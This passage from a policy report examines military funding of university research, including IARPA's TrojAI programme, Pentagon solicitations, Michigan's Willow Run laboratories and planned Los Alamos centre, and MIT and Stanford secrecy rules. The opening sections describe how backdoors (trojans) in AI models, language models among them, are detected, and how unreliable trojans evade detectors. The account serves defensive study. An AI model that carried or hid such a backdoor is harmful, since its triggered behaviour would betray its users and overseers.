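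TrojAI's testing was also unusually open. NIST trained sets of clean and trojaned models and released some of them for practice. A team then submitted its detector as self-contained software, and NIST ran it, without an internet connection, on models the team had never seen. The scores went on a public leaderboard, which was also open to teams outside the programme. The leaderboard listed every submission as well as each team's best score. This does much to solve the problem of withheld failures, because a team could not erase a bad score once NIST had run its detector. Outsiders participated less than IARPA had hoped, but researchers around the world used the data.

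The teams settled on two ways of finding trojans. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model's behaviour to reconstruct the trigger, did best in the programme's contests but needs far more computing power. Neither method solved the problem. Reese and colleagues write that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be sure that the model is clean, and they call large language models a "security crisis" because there are too many possible triggers to search. Some clean models had also picked up accidental weaknesses in training, which detectors kept flagging as trojans.

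One experiment cast doubt on some of the programme's best scores. Detectors were scored from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that a detector ranked every trojaned model above every clean one and 0.5 being no better than guessing. In a 2024 contest on language models, four teams scored 1, but the contest included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans, scores varied widely, and the lowest was about 0.5. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier contest on question answering, weaker trojans had made little difference. Less reliable trojans still matter, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times needs it to work only occasionally.

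The testers also published a null result of their own. Staff at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute used a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that tries to break down a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, to look for a concept corresponding to the "playfully" trojan. They compared the poisoned model with a clean one, using the harmless word "talkative" as a decoy, and could not conclude that the tool had found such a concept.

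IARPA therefore published many unwelcome results, but other results would have been harder for a sponsor to accept. A finding that a threat remains unsolved is also a reason to spend more on it, and Reese and colleagues recommend doing so, remarking that TrojAI seems to be "ending too soon". The models were also stand-ins that NIST had trained for the contests, so nobody had to decide whether to publish a paper showing that a model in use at an intelligence agency contained a backdoor.

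### What the Pentagon asks for when it funds basic research

The publications show what researchers could report once they were funded, but not what they had to offer to get the funding. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied this using the Pentagon's solicitations, which invite researchers to apply for funds. They started with 46,175 solicitations from a public government database, kept the 9,292 from the Department of Defense, and narrowed these to 7,187 PDF files issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

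There were far too many documents to read closely, so the researchers used software to search and sort them. A database let them search for keywords. Another program grouped solicitations whose titles differed by only a few characters, so they could follow the same funding scheme from year to year. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes according to which words tended to occur together. The researchers then read a selection, concentrating on three long-running schemes that the Pentagon classes as basic research and on DARPA solicitations that mention AI.

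The Pentagon defines basic research as the pursuit of knowledge without specific applications or products in mind. Widder and colleagues found that it often had applications in mind anyway when it solicited such research. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a prestigious award for university scientists, quotes the definition and invites "blue sky" ideas, but requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs. It also lists training students for the defence workforce among the fellowship's aims. The Army asked historically Black colleges and universities for research on laser sensing that could help to aim artillery. Widder and colleagues argue that calling research "basic" lets researchers avoid thinking about what it is for, while responding to solicitations teaches them to describe it in military terms.

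Their most telling example is the fellowship's neuroscience topic, which in 2016 included links between brains and machines to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years the Pentagon wanted such links to connect soldiers with AI systems, and wanted brain research to inspire new kinds of AI. A neuroscientist who applied in both periods would have had to pitch their work differently the second time, and perhaps propose a different project.

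But universities also influence the Pentagon. New techniques appeared in the solicitations soon after they became popular among academics. In one social science scheme, officials changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion. Widder and colleagues therefore call the relationship "mutual enlistment".

They also describe a habit of argument they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a method, identify a flaw that prevents its use in the field, and offer money to fix it. This matters for safety research, much of which deals with such flaws. In 2018 one call for basic research referred to the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI. From about 2020, officials increasingly treated military AI as inevitable and its weaknesses as problems still to be solved. In a 2022 call for more trustworthy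 autonomous systems, DARPA described trust as key to the Pentagon's success in adopting them. As with continual learning in AI Forge, the sponsor had largely decided to use the technology and wanted the obstacles removed.

The method has limits, some of which Widder and colleagues acknowledge. They present their findings as indicative and did not set out to survey the whole collection, so they cannot say what proportion of basic research calls refer to the battlefield. They chose examples that illustrate their argument and did not compare them with calls from civilian agencies, which also want research to serve their missions. The main limit is that solicitations show only what the funder wants. A professor can mention soldiers in her proposal and then spend the grant proving theorems. To find out what researchers did with the money, somebody would have to compare the solicitations with the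 contracts, the papers and what became of the results. Widder and colleagues suggest studying the contracts next. Gururaja discloses that military money partly supports his work, though not this study, so it did not stop him from publishing a sharp criticism of its source.

### Open answers to a sponsor's questions

XAI shows why it helps to consider the two kinds of evidence together. DARPA's call described research for intelligence analysts and the operators of autonomous systems, while the test problems involved cooking videos and computer games. Both are accurate. DARPA's diagram of the programme shows an analyst asking why a system has classified a scene as two trucks being loaded, and a method that explains how software recognises chopping and stirring may well help answer that question. The Dallas researchers could be useful to the sponsor without working on military footage or hiding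 their results.

A sponsor can influence which questions researchers ask even when they publish their work openly. That influence is easiest to see in what DARPA's XAI and GARD programmes left out. DARPA defined the user of an explanation as someone who relies on the system, such as an analyst. Someone wrongly flagged as a suspect might also want an explanation, but XAI was not designed to provide one that would help her challenge the decision. Intel illustrated its GARD announcement with a T-shirt whose pattern confuses image-recognition software. GARD treated the pattern as an attack to defend against, but a better defence leaves a protester worse off if she wears the shirt to stop a camera from picking her out of a crowd.

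A defence agency has no duty to pay for research on either person's behalf, and the omissions do little harm if another funder pays for it. The omissions also don't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, since many of the researchers were probably already interested in these problems. The best way to measure the money's influence would be to compare the proposals DARPA accepted with those it rejected, and to ask the applicants what they would have studied otherwise. Even that might not settle the question, because historians still disagree about how far military money changed the course of Cold War physics, though they have long had access to the records.

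## Willow Run and Los Alamos: two weapons-research partnerships at the University of Michigan

The university researchers on XAI, GARD and TrojAI published much of what they found, but the Willow Run Laboratories, which the University of Michigan owned from 1946 to 1972, did mainly secret work. The university now plans to build a computing centre where Los Alamos National Laboratory would do nuclear weapons research. Rohde, who teaches history and public policy at Michigan, argues that the university's experience with Willow Run is a warning about the new centre. She wrote her August 2026 report while the university was still deciding about the project, which she plainly opposes. Her account of Willow Run relies heavily on a 2018 article by Salem Elzway, so the two are not independent sources.

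### A weapons laboratory outside Ann Arbor

During the Second World War, Michigan held more than thirty classified contracts, and its professors did the work in their campus laboratories. They found ways to jam radar and to manufacture RDX, a powerful explosive. After the war, university leaders wanted to keep the military contracts but move them away from ordinary teaching and research. In 1946 they established the Willow Run Laboratories at an airport about 15 miles from downtown Ann Arbor, where Ford had built bombers. The federal government sold the site for $1 on the understanding that the university would use it for military research.

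The Air Force, Army and Navy paid for the work at Willow Run, most of it classified. Staff helped develop the BOMARC missile, defences against ballistic missiles, and infrared and acoustic systems for detecting people on battlefields and in jungles. About half the employees had doctorates, but the university did not let them join its faculty. A committee of university officials with security clearances reviewed the contracts and results.

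This separation caused trouble from the start. In 1949 the director complained that the laboratories did not contribute to the university's educational mission. Professors had no interest in such applied weapons work. Cut off from campus and having to satisfy their sponsors, the staff had low morale and often left.

In the 1950s university leaders asked a committee of science and engineering professors to assess the Willow Run laboratories. The members asked whether a university should take on projects that its faculty would not normally consider, or recruit scientists who would never teach. They could not "agree on any basic justification" for Michigan's part in applied weapons research. They briefly considered ending it, then decided that the university should not lose the money. In 1956 the BOMARC contract was worth $9 million, or about $112 million today. Project Michigan, a contract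 for combat surveillance technology, was worth another $9 million in 1959 alone, and by 1963 it had generated $28 million.

### "Painting projects blue"

The committee recommended closer ties between Willow Run and the campus. The university gave a few of the laboratories' staff joint appointments and set aside $250,000 from Project Michigan, about 5% of the contract, for grants to professors. The grants paid for "basic research in fields having possible applications to combat surveillance".

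Some grants went to obvious candidates, such as physicists and engineers working on turbulence, semiconductor materials and radar detection, but others went to psychologists, psychiatrists and philosophers. The psychologists and psychiatrists recast their laboratory studies of motivation, stress and group problem-solving as research on surveillance systems, and the philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit the programme. Willow Run's oversight committee explained that such research was relevant to designing advanced computers and to the problem of operators overloaded with surveillance data.

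A sponsor names a broad problem and offers more money than anyone else. Researchers who want the money describe their interests in terms of that problem, the sponsor funds the proposals it finds most useful, and other researchers notice which ones won. Defence sponsors called this "painting projects blue", and it requires no coercion. Rohde quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who argues that security agencies did not need to direct research in detail, because their grants could "orient scientists… toward a general problem area".

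The pressure to present research as useful to the military is greatest when other funding is scarce. In 1949 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96% of federal research funding for the physical sciences and engineering on US campuses, so physicists had few other places to apply. By the mid-1960s, three-quarters of new physics PhDs had specialised in nuclear or solid-state physics, the fields that security agencies funded most generously. Rohde fears that recent cuts to the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, the main civilian funder of medical research, will put researchers under similar pressure.

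The Michigan grants' effect on research is harder to establish. Edwards also describes grant writing as "a kind of make-believe". If a psychologist merely retitled an experiment she had always planned, the Army paid for work she had chosen herself and got little in return, but if she dropped a study of children to test tired radar operators, the Army changed her question. Rohde shows that professors redescribed their work and that the philosophers altered theirs, but she gives no example of an abandoned project. Even a new title can affect the research later, though, because a researcher who wants her grant renewed has to show progress on what she promised.

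In the same years, Michigan also ran the Michigan Memorial-Phoenix Project, launched in 1948 to fund research on peaceful uses of the atom as a memorial to Michigan's dead of both world wars. Its creators refused federal money because they expected it to limit researchers' independence, publication and international collaboration. The work was unclassified, and the project's reactor trained engineers and physicists from around the world. Rohde credits the project with helping to develop the bubble chamber, a particle detector that led to a Nobel Prize. The Phoenix Project therefore did well on the tests that Willow Run failed, but it was much smaller. By 1955 it had attracted about $7.4 million in gifts, less than Project Michigan was worth in 1959 alone.

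### The 1968 rules and the 1972 separation

In 1960 the university merged Willow Run into its Institute of Science and Technology. According to *World War Fostered Willow Run Labs*, a student newspaper article (Johnston, 1965), the aim was to bring the laboratories and their $8 million research budget closer to the university's own work. Critics still asked why a university was running a secret laboratory. Its defenders replied that Michigan had an "inferred obligation" to help solve national security problems, and that an academic institution was a better place for the work than a profit-seeking company. They also warned that Michigan, which ranked fifth among universities for defence contracts, would fall behind if it stopped.

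University leaders sometimes described military work as civilian, which Rohde calls the inverse of painting projects blue. President Harlan Hatcher told the public that a $10 million observatory for tracking ballistic missiles would study "space vehicles in flight". Willow Run's researchers told the student newspaper that the observatory's non-military uses were one of their favourite jokes.

Secrecy also hindered environmental research. Willow Run's remote-sensing experts tried to share their technology with Michigan's environmental scientists, who could have used it to detect oil spills, deforestation and diseased corn. The military sponsors, who thought the technology too important to reveal, blocked them.

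The Vietnam War brought the dispute to a head. Willow Run's specialists in sound and ground vibration developed technology that US forces used to detect guerrillas, and some staff travelled to Vietnam and Thailand to assist those forces. A Vietnam-era article from The Michigan Daily, which a website reposted in 2019, describes the laboratories' part in classified symposia on missile defence and counterinsurgency. ARPA, the Pentagon research agency that later became DARPA, sponsored the symposia.

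In 1965, faculty discontent led to a five-year investigation of classified research. In 1968, the Faculty Senate and the regents, who govern the university, approved new rules for sponsored research. The university would no longer sign any contract for research whose "specific purpose" was "to destroy human life or incapacitate human beings". It would also refuse contracts that required outside approval before publication, unless the research would "make a significant contribution to the advancement of knowledge".

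Both rules left room for argument. The designers of a sensor that located people in a jungle could argue that killing was not its specific purpose. The publication rule allowed secrecy whenever reviewers agreed that the research would contribute significantly to knowledge, which most scientists believe about their own work. Rohde writes that Willow Run's contracts did not meet the new standard, but the university kept the laboratories for another four years. Existing contracts may have continued, or the reviewers may have read the exceptions more generously than she does.

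In 1972 the regents cut the university's ties with Willow Run, in the same period that MIT and Stanford each gave up a large defence laboratory. According to *UM Does Big Things*, a history of the university's large research projects, Willow Run became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, a private non-profit that contributed to remote sensing for military and environmental uses. Rohde calls the separation a "closure" and writes that it harmed neither Michigan's intellectual life nor the country's security. But because the research continued under a new owner, the separation can't show whether the country could have managed without it.

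Rohde's evidence that the university did not suffer is also thin. She cites a magazine ranking that placed Michigan fifth in the country in 1983, eleven years later. *Pentagon Midwest*, written by the organisers of a University of Michigan history forum that had Rohde on its panel, says that Michigan's excellence in science and engineering "owes much to its Cold War ties to the US military", but that it involved ethical compromises. This is about military ties in general, so it doesn't settle how much Willow Run contributed.

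### The Los Alamos computing centre

Los Alamos designs and maintains nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The United States voluntarily refrains from live nuclear tests, so the laboratory uses powerful computers to study whether ageing warheads are still safe and reliable. Its site in New Mexico is running out of the space and water that these computers need.

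In May 2024 Los Alamos and the University of Michigan began a five-year, $15 million collaboration on advanced computing, and in December they announced plans for a $1.25 billion facility. On 19 November 2026 the regents voted 7–1 to approve $785 million in construction costs (Giella 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*). Paul Brown, the dissenting regent, objected that the university had not properly consulted the people of Ypsilanti Township, where it plans to build. The township says it will sue (Samilton 2026, *U-M Regents approve 'research computing center' in Ypsilanti Township*). The university expects construction to begin in late 2027.

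Supporters mainly argue that Michigan's researchers need more computing power. In the University of Michigan's *Open house shows impact of computational research facility* (2026), the project's leader, engineering professor Steven Ceccio, called it "a generational opportunity" to give researchers the tools for urgent problems. However, most of the space is for Los Alamos. The university's online FAQ lists a federal building of 240,000 square feet, which will house classified research, and an academic building of about 50,000. That gives Los Alamos 83% of the space, close to Rohde's figure of 85%. Its share of the power and computing capacity may be nearer 90%, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *University of Michigan regents override community opposition* (2026), a partisan account by an outlet that opposes the project.

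### Who pays

The university's published budget consists of $300 million from Los Alamos, $220 million directly from the university, $630 million in financing that the university will arrange, and a $100 million state grant. The university's president, Domenico Grasso, confirmed in an October letter to Debbie Dingell, a member of Congress who has pressed for details of the project, that Los Alamos has not promised its part. A Los Alamos spokesperson told Giella that any funding would require a separate agreement and that the classified centre was not in NNSA's budget plans for the coming years. On the day of the vote, Ceccio said that Los Alamos or other tenants would not invest money upfront "but they would help us defray the cost", according to the World Socialist Web Site.

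The university could therefore have to borrow most of the money and rely on rent from a tenant that has not yet committed. Willow Run carried much less financial risk, since the government sold the site for $1 and military sponsors paid for the research. A university with hundreds of millions of dollars of debt on a building designed for one tenant will find it hard to object to anything the tenant does there.

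Rohde says the university is responsible for $850 million and compares this with the $699 million that Michigan invested in all its research in the 2025 fiscal year. She concludes that its support for Los Alamos will "dwarf" its investment in everything else. This is an exaggeration, because she compares the one-off cost of a facility with a single year of research spending. Spread over 20 years, $850 million comes to about $42 million a year before interest, or 6% of the 2025 figure. Rent could cover some of that, and part of the money is for the university's own building. The bigger worry is that the university would be left with the whole debt if Los Alamos never moved in.

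### What the university will know

Rohde reports that University of Michigan officials have acknowledged they will most likely not know what Los Alamos does in its building. The university would thus have less oversight than it had at Willow Run, where officials with clearances could at least read the contracts.

In January 2026 the student newspaper asked Patrick Fitch, the deputy director of Los Alamos, whether the laboratory would use its part of the centre for nuclear weapons research, and he replied, "The short answer is yes." One of the two planned computers would handle secret data for the weapons programme. ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that Fitch also said the research would include plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads.

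In a July letter written jointly with the director of Los Alamos, Grasso (2026) assured Dingell that nobody would produce or store nuclear weapons at the centre. The two men were more tentative than Fitch about weapons research, writing that the laboratory's work there "could" serve its core mission of giving the US military options for nuclear deterrence, and that it "would be reasonable to assume" that computing facilities supported by its budgets contribute to nuclear security. The university's online answers are inconsistent. In one, the university states that facilities handling "sensitive information" are located at specialised federal sites, "not university-based research environments". Further down the same page, it includes classified research in its description of the federal building.

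The university also describes the weapons research as a way to keep existing warheads safe and reliable. Epperson (2026) reports in *U-M's proposed computing center draws concerns over role in nuclear weapons modernization* that nonproliferation experts say it could contribute to new weapons as well. People without a clearance won't be able to check which description is right, and by its own officials' account, the university probably won't be able to either.

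### AI's place in the plans

The University of Michigan announced the project as an AI research center in its press release *U-M, Los Alamos National Laboratory to jointly develop Michigan-based AI research center* (2024). Gault (2026), in *University Approves Nuclear Weapons Data Center, Township Vows to Fight On*, notes that the university now calls it a "research computing center". AI is still part of the plans, however. The university's examples of research that could benefit include AI for drug discovery, ways to train models with less energy, and a tool that analyses brain tissue during surgery, which has already reduced the rate of residual cancer tissue from 1 in 4 to 1 in 25.

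None of these examples is AI safety research, but a group at Michigan could use the academic building to run large safety experiments on models with public weights without asking a company for credits. The university says research in this building will be unclassified and openly published. Its wording matches the definition of fundamental research in NSDD-189, so the promise is strong if the eventual agreement with Los Alamos includes it.

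The plans for AI in the federal building are much less clear. Jay Coghlan, who runs a group that monitors Los Alamos, told Gault that the project was "the clearest example of the pending merger of AI and nuclear weapons". The university says the centre will provide no real-time support in a conflict. That would rule out using its computers to run an AI system for nuclear command, but Los Alamos could still develop or test one there. If the laboratory found that an AI model misjudged the condition of ageing warheads, the finding would be very important to AI safety researchers, but the university that owned the building might never hear of it.

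### How far Willow Run predicts the new centre

Like Willow Run, the new centre will stand miles from campus and be used mainly for secret weapons research. Supporters of both have cited national security, prestige and peaceful applications. Rohde is right that these arguments did not resolve the conflict at Willow Run, and she has good reason to doubt that they will now.

University employees did the secret work at Willow Run, under contracts the university had signed, whereas Los Alamos would be a tenant with its own scientists. Michigan would have less responsibility for their research and less say over it. The 1968 rules applied to contracts for sponsored research, and a similar rule today might not cover a lease. People who object to a university's own scientists doing secret work may find this arrangement easier to accept. It doesn't address the objection to the university helping to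 build nuclear weapons, and people who object on those grounds may think it worse, since Michigan would be paying for much of the facility.

Willow Run also had no space for open research comparable to the academic building. Michigan has long done open work with Los Alamos. By the university's count, the two have published nearly 2,000 papers together, and Los Alamos manages $40 million in research contracts with Michigan. So the partnership has not stopped researchers from publishing, though the papers don't show who chose the questions. Fitch has described a "loop" in which the centre's non-weapons research "spins into nuclear weapons". Such a loop gives Los Alamos a reason to favour some open projects over others.

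Rohde predicts that the partnership will "reorient entire fields of inquiry", but her history doesn't support so strong a forecast. Military agencies reshaped physics when they supplied nearly all the federal money for it, and Los Alamos has no comparable influence over scientific computing. Michigan's researchers already do high-performance computing without the new centre, as Rohde points out. A narrower forecast is more plausible. If Los Alamos has a say in who gets time on the academic computers, professors will have a reason to present their projects as useful to the sponsor, as the psychologists did under Project Michigan. They will have much less reason to do so if a university committee allocates the time on scientific merit.

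Los Alamos's building will be closed to almost all foreign researchers, because the classified work requires clearances. The university says the academic building is for its faculty, staff, students and partners, but it doesn't say whether nationality will affect access. Rohde expects international collaboration to decline. A written promise to treat foreign students like any others would be good evidence against her prediction.

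No promise of this kind would fully satisfy Rohde, because she objects both to integrating the centre with the university and to keeping it separate. She argues that integration would draw professors towards weapons research, and that separation would leave most of the centre with no role in the university's mission. If both objections are sound, a university should not host such a laboratory on any terms. That position is reasonable, and the committee of the 1950s came close to it, but it depends on what one thinks universities are for. Someone who believes universities have a duty to help defend the country could read the same history and conclude that separation is a sensible precaution.

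The university can still negotiate, because construction is a year away and Los Alamos has not committed any money. It could ask for sole control over time on the academic computers and for a guarantee that Los Alamos will not review papers based on work done on them. It could also revive the best feature of Willow Run, a committee of university officials with the clearances to find out what happens in the secret part of the building.

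## MIT and Stanford after 1969: bans on classified work and what they changed

In 1969, protests against the Vietnam War forced MIT and Stanford to reconsider their military research. Each university separated from one large laboratory, and both now keep almost all classified research off campus. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, where classified work continues.

### MIT's two laboratories

A group of MIT professors and students organised a research stoppage on 4 March 1969. According to *In the Public Interest* (2002), an MIT faculty committee's report on secrecy, they wanted to turn science away from military technology and towards environmental and social problems.

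The dispute centred on two laboratories that did secret work. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which Charles Stark Draper had built up since the 1930s, designed guidance systems for nuclear missiles and for the Apollo moon missions. Lincoln Laboratory began in the early 1950s as an air defence project and specialised in radar and electronics.

MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a 22-member panel chaired by William Pounds, the dean of the university's management school. The Pounds Panel reported in May and October 1969. It recommended that MIT keep both laboratories but take on more civilian projects, involve the laboratories more in teaching, reduce secrecy and set up a standing committee to review their work.

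The panel's disagreements showed how hard that committee's job would be. According to Time's *Universities*, all the members thought the Poseidon, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, was past the stage of basic research and no longer belonged in a university laboratory. They disagreed about research on vertical take-off aircraft, which most members defended because the aircraft could speed up travel between cities. Noam Chomsky, the linguist and anti-war campaigner, argued that the aircraft would mainly be used to put down insurgencies in other countries. MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972) contains evidence for both sides, since it names the US Army as the sponsor and short passenger flights as a logical next step.

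In October 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, announced that the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon missile guidance would end. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that he was unsure whether MIT could find the money to convert its laboratories to civilian work, since the Defense Department paid for much of their research. If it could not, he said, MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories completely.

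The executive committee of MIT's governing board then barred "new work related to systems intended for operational deployment as military weapons". On 20 May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT could not run the Instrumentation Laboratory under this rule and would give it up, but would keep Lincoln. Another Crimson article, *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*, quotes MIT's vice president for research, Albert Hill, describing Lincoln's research as "not so close to the hardware". MIT renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory after Draper and ran it as a separate division until 1973, when it became an independent non-profit corporation.

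MIT decided which laboratories to keep based on how close their work came to a finished weapon. That distinction matters to professors who do not want their university to build missiles, but it does not make research more open, because outsiders cannot read either a secret radar study or a secret missile design.

### Stanford and its research institute

In April 1969, students spent nine days occupying Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory, a campus building where engineers did secret research on electronic warfare. On 24 April the faculty senate adopted a policy called "Secrecy in Research", the first version of the university's *Openness in Research* (1969).

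The students also objected to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation that the university had founded in 1946 and whose work included counterinsurgency. Many wanted Stanford to keep SRI so that the university could end the research they opposed. The trustees instead separated it from the university, and SRI became an independent non-profit in 1970.

The protesters at both universities got less than they had asked for. At MIT they had called for a change in what scientists worked on, and the Pounds Panel had proposed keeping the laboratories to change their work. Separating the laboratories removed the universities' names from the research, but also ended any influence the universities had over it.

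### Where the military work went

MIT's accounts for the first year after Johnson's announcement show how large the laboratories were. The table gives research spending in millions of dollars. Draper's figures include money it had committed but not yet spent, and its 1969–70 figure is calculated from the 8% fall MIT reported for the following year.

| | 1969–70 | 1970–71 | Forecast for 1971–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
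| MIT campus | 58 | 62 | 69 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | 64 | 59 | 70 |
| Draper Laboratory | about 50 | 46 | at least 42.8 |

Draper thus accounted for more than a quarter of MIT's research spending in 1970–71, and MIT's own military research fell sharply when the laboratory left, but the country's did not. Draper had cut its staff by about 10% in a year, to 1,714, but Johnson described a general downturn in its main field and NASA was also reducing its funding, neither of which had much to do with the protests. At the time, Draper was still part of MIT, and its staff were preparing manufacturing instructions for a new generation of guidance sensors and testing systems they had built for the Air Force. They also reported that Poseidon's guidance equipment, which they had designed, had performed well on submarine patrols.

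SRI also stayed in defence research. Half a century later it gave its name to one of the four TrojAI teams.

Lincoln diversified a little. Its air traffic control staff rose from 10 to 28 in 1970–71 and its health care programme doubled in size, but MIT acknowledged that civilian projects remained a small part of the total. Wikipedia's article *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* gives its budget for the 2024 fiscal year as $1 billion and its staff as 4,500. Lincoln's 1971 spending was about $460 million in 2024 prices, so its budget has more than doubled after inflation.

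Rohde includes MIT in a list of universities that cut ties with their defence laboratories because they found the labs at odds with their values. MIT did so with Draper but not with Lincoln. She also writes that security funding returned to campuses in the 1980s on a much smaller scale, but it is large now. In 2022, fourteen universities each received at least $100 million from the Pentagon, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The military showers universities with hundreds of millions of dollars*, an article critical of such funding. Johns Hopkins, which runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, received $1.4 billion.

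MIT and Draper still worked together after they separated. By 2002 Draper was supporting 50 to 60 MIT graduate students and awarding about $2 million a year in research money to universities, 85% of it to MIT. Several professors went there to read classified documents. Despite the aims of the 1969 protests, the 2002 committee recommended that MIT strengthen the relationship and use Draper as an off-campus site for classified work.

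### What the rules say today

MIT had restricted secret research on campus before the protests. Its 1966 policy allowed contracts with security provisions "only in the most exceptional circumstances", except at the Instrumentation and Lincoln laboratories. In 1975 the university began requiring the provost, its chief academic officer, to approve each exception, and by 2002 no provost had approved one.

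The 2002 committee reconsidered the policy after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the federal government wanted more control over research. Its chair, Sheila Widnall, was a former Secretary of the Air Force, and the committee described classified research at Lincoln as a service to the nation. It still recommended a complete ban on classified research on campus. The committee reasoned that secret projects would divide professors and students by whether they had clearances, and that department heads would need clearances to judge their colleagues' work. Officials might also classify a student's thesis partway through.

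The committee also objected to restrictions that fall short of classification. Contracting officers had begun asking to review papers for "sensitive" information, a term nobody had defined, and MIT had refused every time. The government has since created and defined the category of controlled unclassified information. This addresses the complaint about vagueness, but not the committee's wider objection to sponsors controlling who may see research.

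MIT's rule on open research, which exempts Lincoln Laboratory, generally bars classified research on campus and research that needs a sponsor's permission to publish. It also says that foreign students and scholars should not be "singled out for restriction" once they are at MIT. Any exception must be crucially important to MIT's educational mission and "demonstrably necessary for the national good".

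Stanford defines openness more broadly, as access for all interested persons to a project's underlying data and processes as well as its final results. Its *Openness in Research Checklist* tells staff that Stanford allows no research programme that requires secrecy, apart from exceptions named in its policy. The broader definition suits AI evaluation well, because outsiders cannot check a model's published error rate if the team withholds the test questions.

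Harvard University's *Openness in Research* (2014) has basic rules that look as strict as MIT's, but it allows wider exceptions. Harvard will not undertake classified research or sign a contract that stops it from disclosing the sponsor's identity. Sponsors may see a paper up to 30 days early and comment on it, but they may not demand changes. However, a researcher or school may choose to accept restrictions that come with a federal award. The policy "sets no explicit limits" on the amount of restricted research and relies on the expectation that such projects will remain a small fraction of the total. Restrictions based on citizenship need approval from the researcher's school and then from the vice provost's office.

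The rules at MIT and Stanford do not appear to have changed in 2025 or 2026. In August 2026, MIT's *Research Policy and Research Support* still referred to the rule on open research for the rare cases when the university accepts restrictions. Stanford's current rules date from April 2016.

AI Forge could soon test these rules. MIT and Harvard have both joined its forum, and Harvard has a procedure for accepting the programme's condition that the government approve foreign team members. At MIT, any restriction on access needs the provost's approval, and one more interpretability project seems unlikely to be "demonstrably necessary for the national good". The provost might decide that the condition does not restrict access to MIT's research, since a foreign student could still work on something else, but the rule would then cover very little.

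Rules about contracts also don't cover unwritten agreements, which a university's contracts office never sees and so cannot refuse. The 2002 committee had heard that professors sometimes felt pressure to reach private understandings with sponsors to get funding. A sponsor might want results early, or suggest that a particular graduate student was unsuitable. The committee asked MIT to discourage such deals and to give professors and students somewhere to raise them.

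### The Air Force comes back to campus

In 2019 MIT and the US Air Force set up a joint AI research programme, the AI Accelerator, on the main campus in Cambridge. *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence* (Klare, 2023) gives its funding as $15 million, but the partners' original announcement gave a figure of about $15 million a year. Officers and enlisted airmen work on projects with professors and students, and Lincoln Laboratory contributes facilities and expertise. MIT had kept its largest military projects away from the main campus for fifty years, so the Accelerator shows how well the campus rules work when the sponsor's personnel are on site.

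Neither partner appears to have published the full agreement, so its publication terms have to be inferred. Because the work takes place on campus, MIT's rule should prevent the Air Force from vetoing papers unless the provost grants an exception. But in 2002 Lincoln's contract required its staff to get government approval before releasing any information, classified or not. The committee warned that a professor who collaborated with them could face Pentagon review of her papers even if Lincoln did not fund her work. It called this inconsistent with its recommendations and suggested a separate fund for open collaboration. If Lincoln's contract still has this clause, two Accelerator papers on the same subject could face different rules depending on who wrote them.

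The programme has published research. In 2020 researchers released SEVIR, a public collection of radar and satellite images of storms for training weather-forecasting models. In 2023 an MIT team described Air-Guardian, a system that compares where a pilot is looking with what an AI co-pilot is attending to, and steps in when the two diverge. The Accelerator paid for part of that research. Air-Guardian is a contribution to AI safety, and a civilian airline could use the idea as easily as an air force.

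Both projects also benefit the Air Force, which flies in bad weather and wants to keep its pilots safe. MIT never denied this. When the university announced the programme, Maria Zuber, then its vice president for research, said participants would bring their expertise "to advance Air Force mission areas" and that researchers could choose whether to take part.

Klare, a professor emeritus of peace studies, finds the presence of airmen on campus alarming in itself, and he complains that MIT and other universities accepted such programmes without serious debate. The second complaint is stronger. An airman who writes code with a doctoral student does not make her less free, and he may learn why a system is not ready to use. Who decides which projects get money matters much more. In a debate, faculty could have asked for the procedure for choosing projects and the publication terms in writing.

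### Did military money redirect science?

Even if every Accelerator paper is open and every participant is a volunteer, the Air Force could still influence what MIT's computer scientists study by paying for some subjects and not others. Historians have argued since the 1980s about whether military funding influenced American physics in this way.

In a 1987 study of quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser, Paul Forman argued that military support had drawn physicists away from the search for basic understanding and towards techniques their sponsors could use, though the physicists believed throughout that they were following their own interests. Stuart Leslie made a similar case about MIT and Stanford in *The Cold War and American Science* (1993). He writes that the Defense Department "became the biggest patron of American science" in the decade after the Second World War (quoted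 in Responsible Statecraft).

Rohde takes the same side and adds examples from teaching. Electrical engineering courses gave more time to electromagnetic waves and communications, which the military needed for electronic warfare. Some physicists dismissed speculative work on cosmology and quantum theory as "not even being 'real physics'". Her main statistic is that the defence and atomic agencies provided 96% of federal campus funding for the physical sciences in 1949.

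Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990. He did not dispute that defence agencies had paid for most of the research, but he objected that Forman's argument assumes a purer physics from which the military led scientists astray, and that nobody can say what that physics would have been. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do, and their work for defence agencies was as genuine as any physics done before the war. He also saw physicists as partners who gained influence over military policy, rather than as captives of the state. Rohde cites his article for the history of university-run laboratories but does not answer his argument.

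The 96% figure is inconclusive. It covers only federal money, so it leaves out spending by universities, foundations and companies. It also comes from the year before Congress created the National Science Foundation, when hardly any civilian agency existed to fund physics. Most importantly, it measures the source of the money, not the content of the research. An agency could have supplied 96% of the funds without changing what physicists studied.

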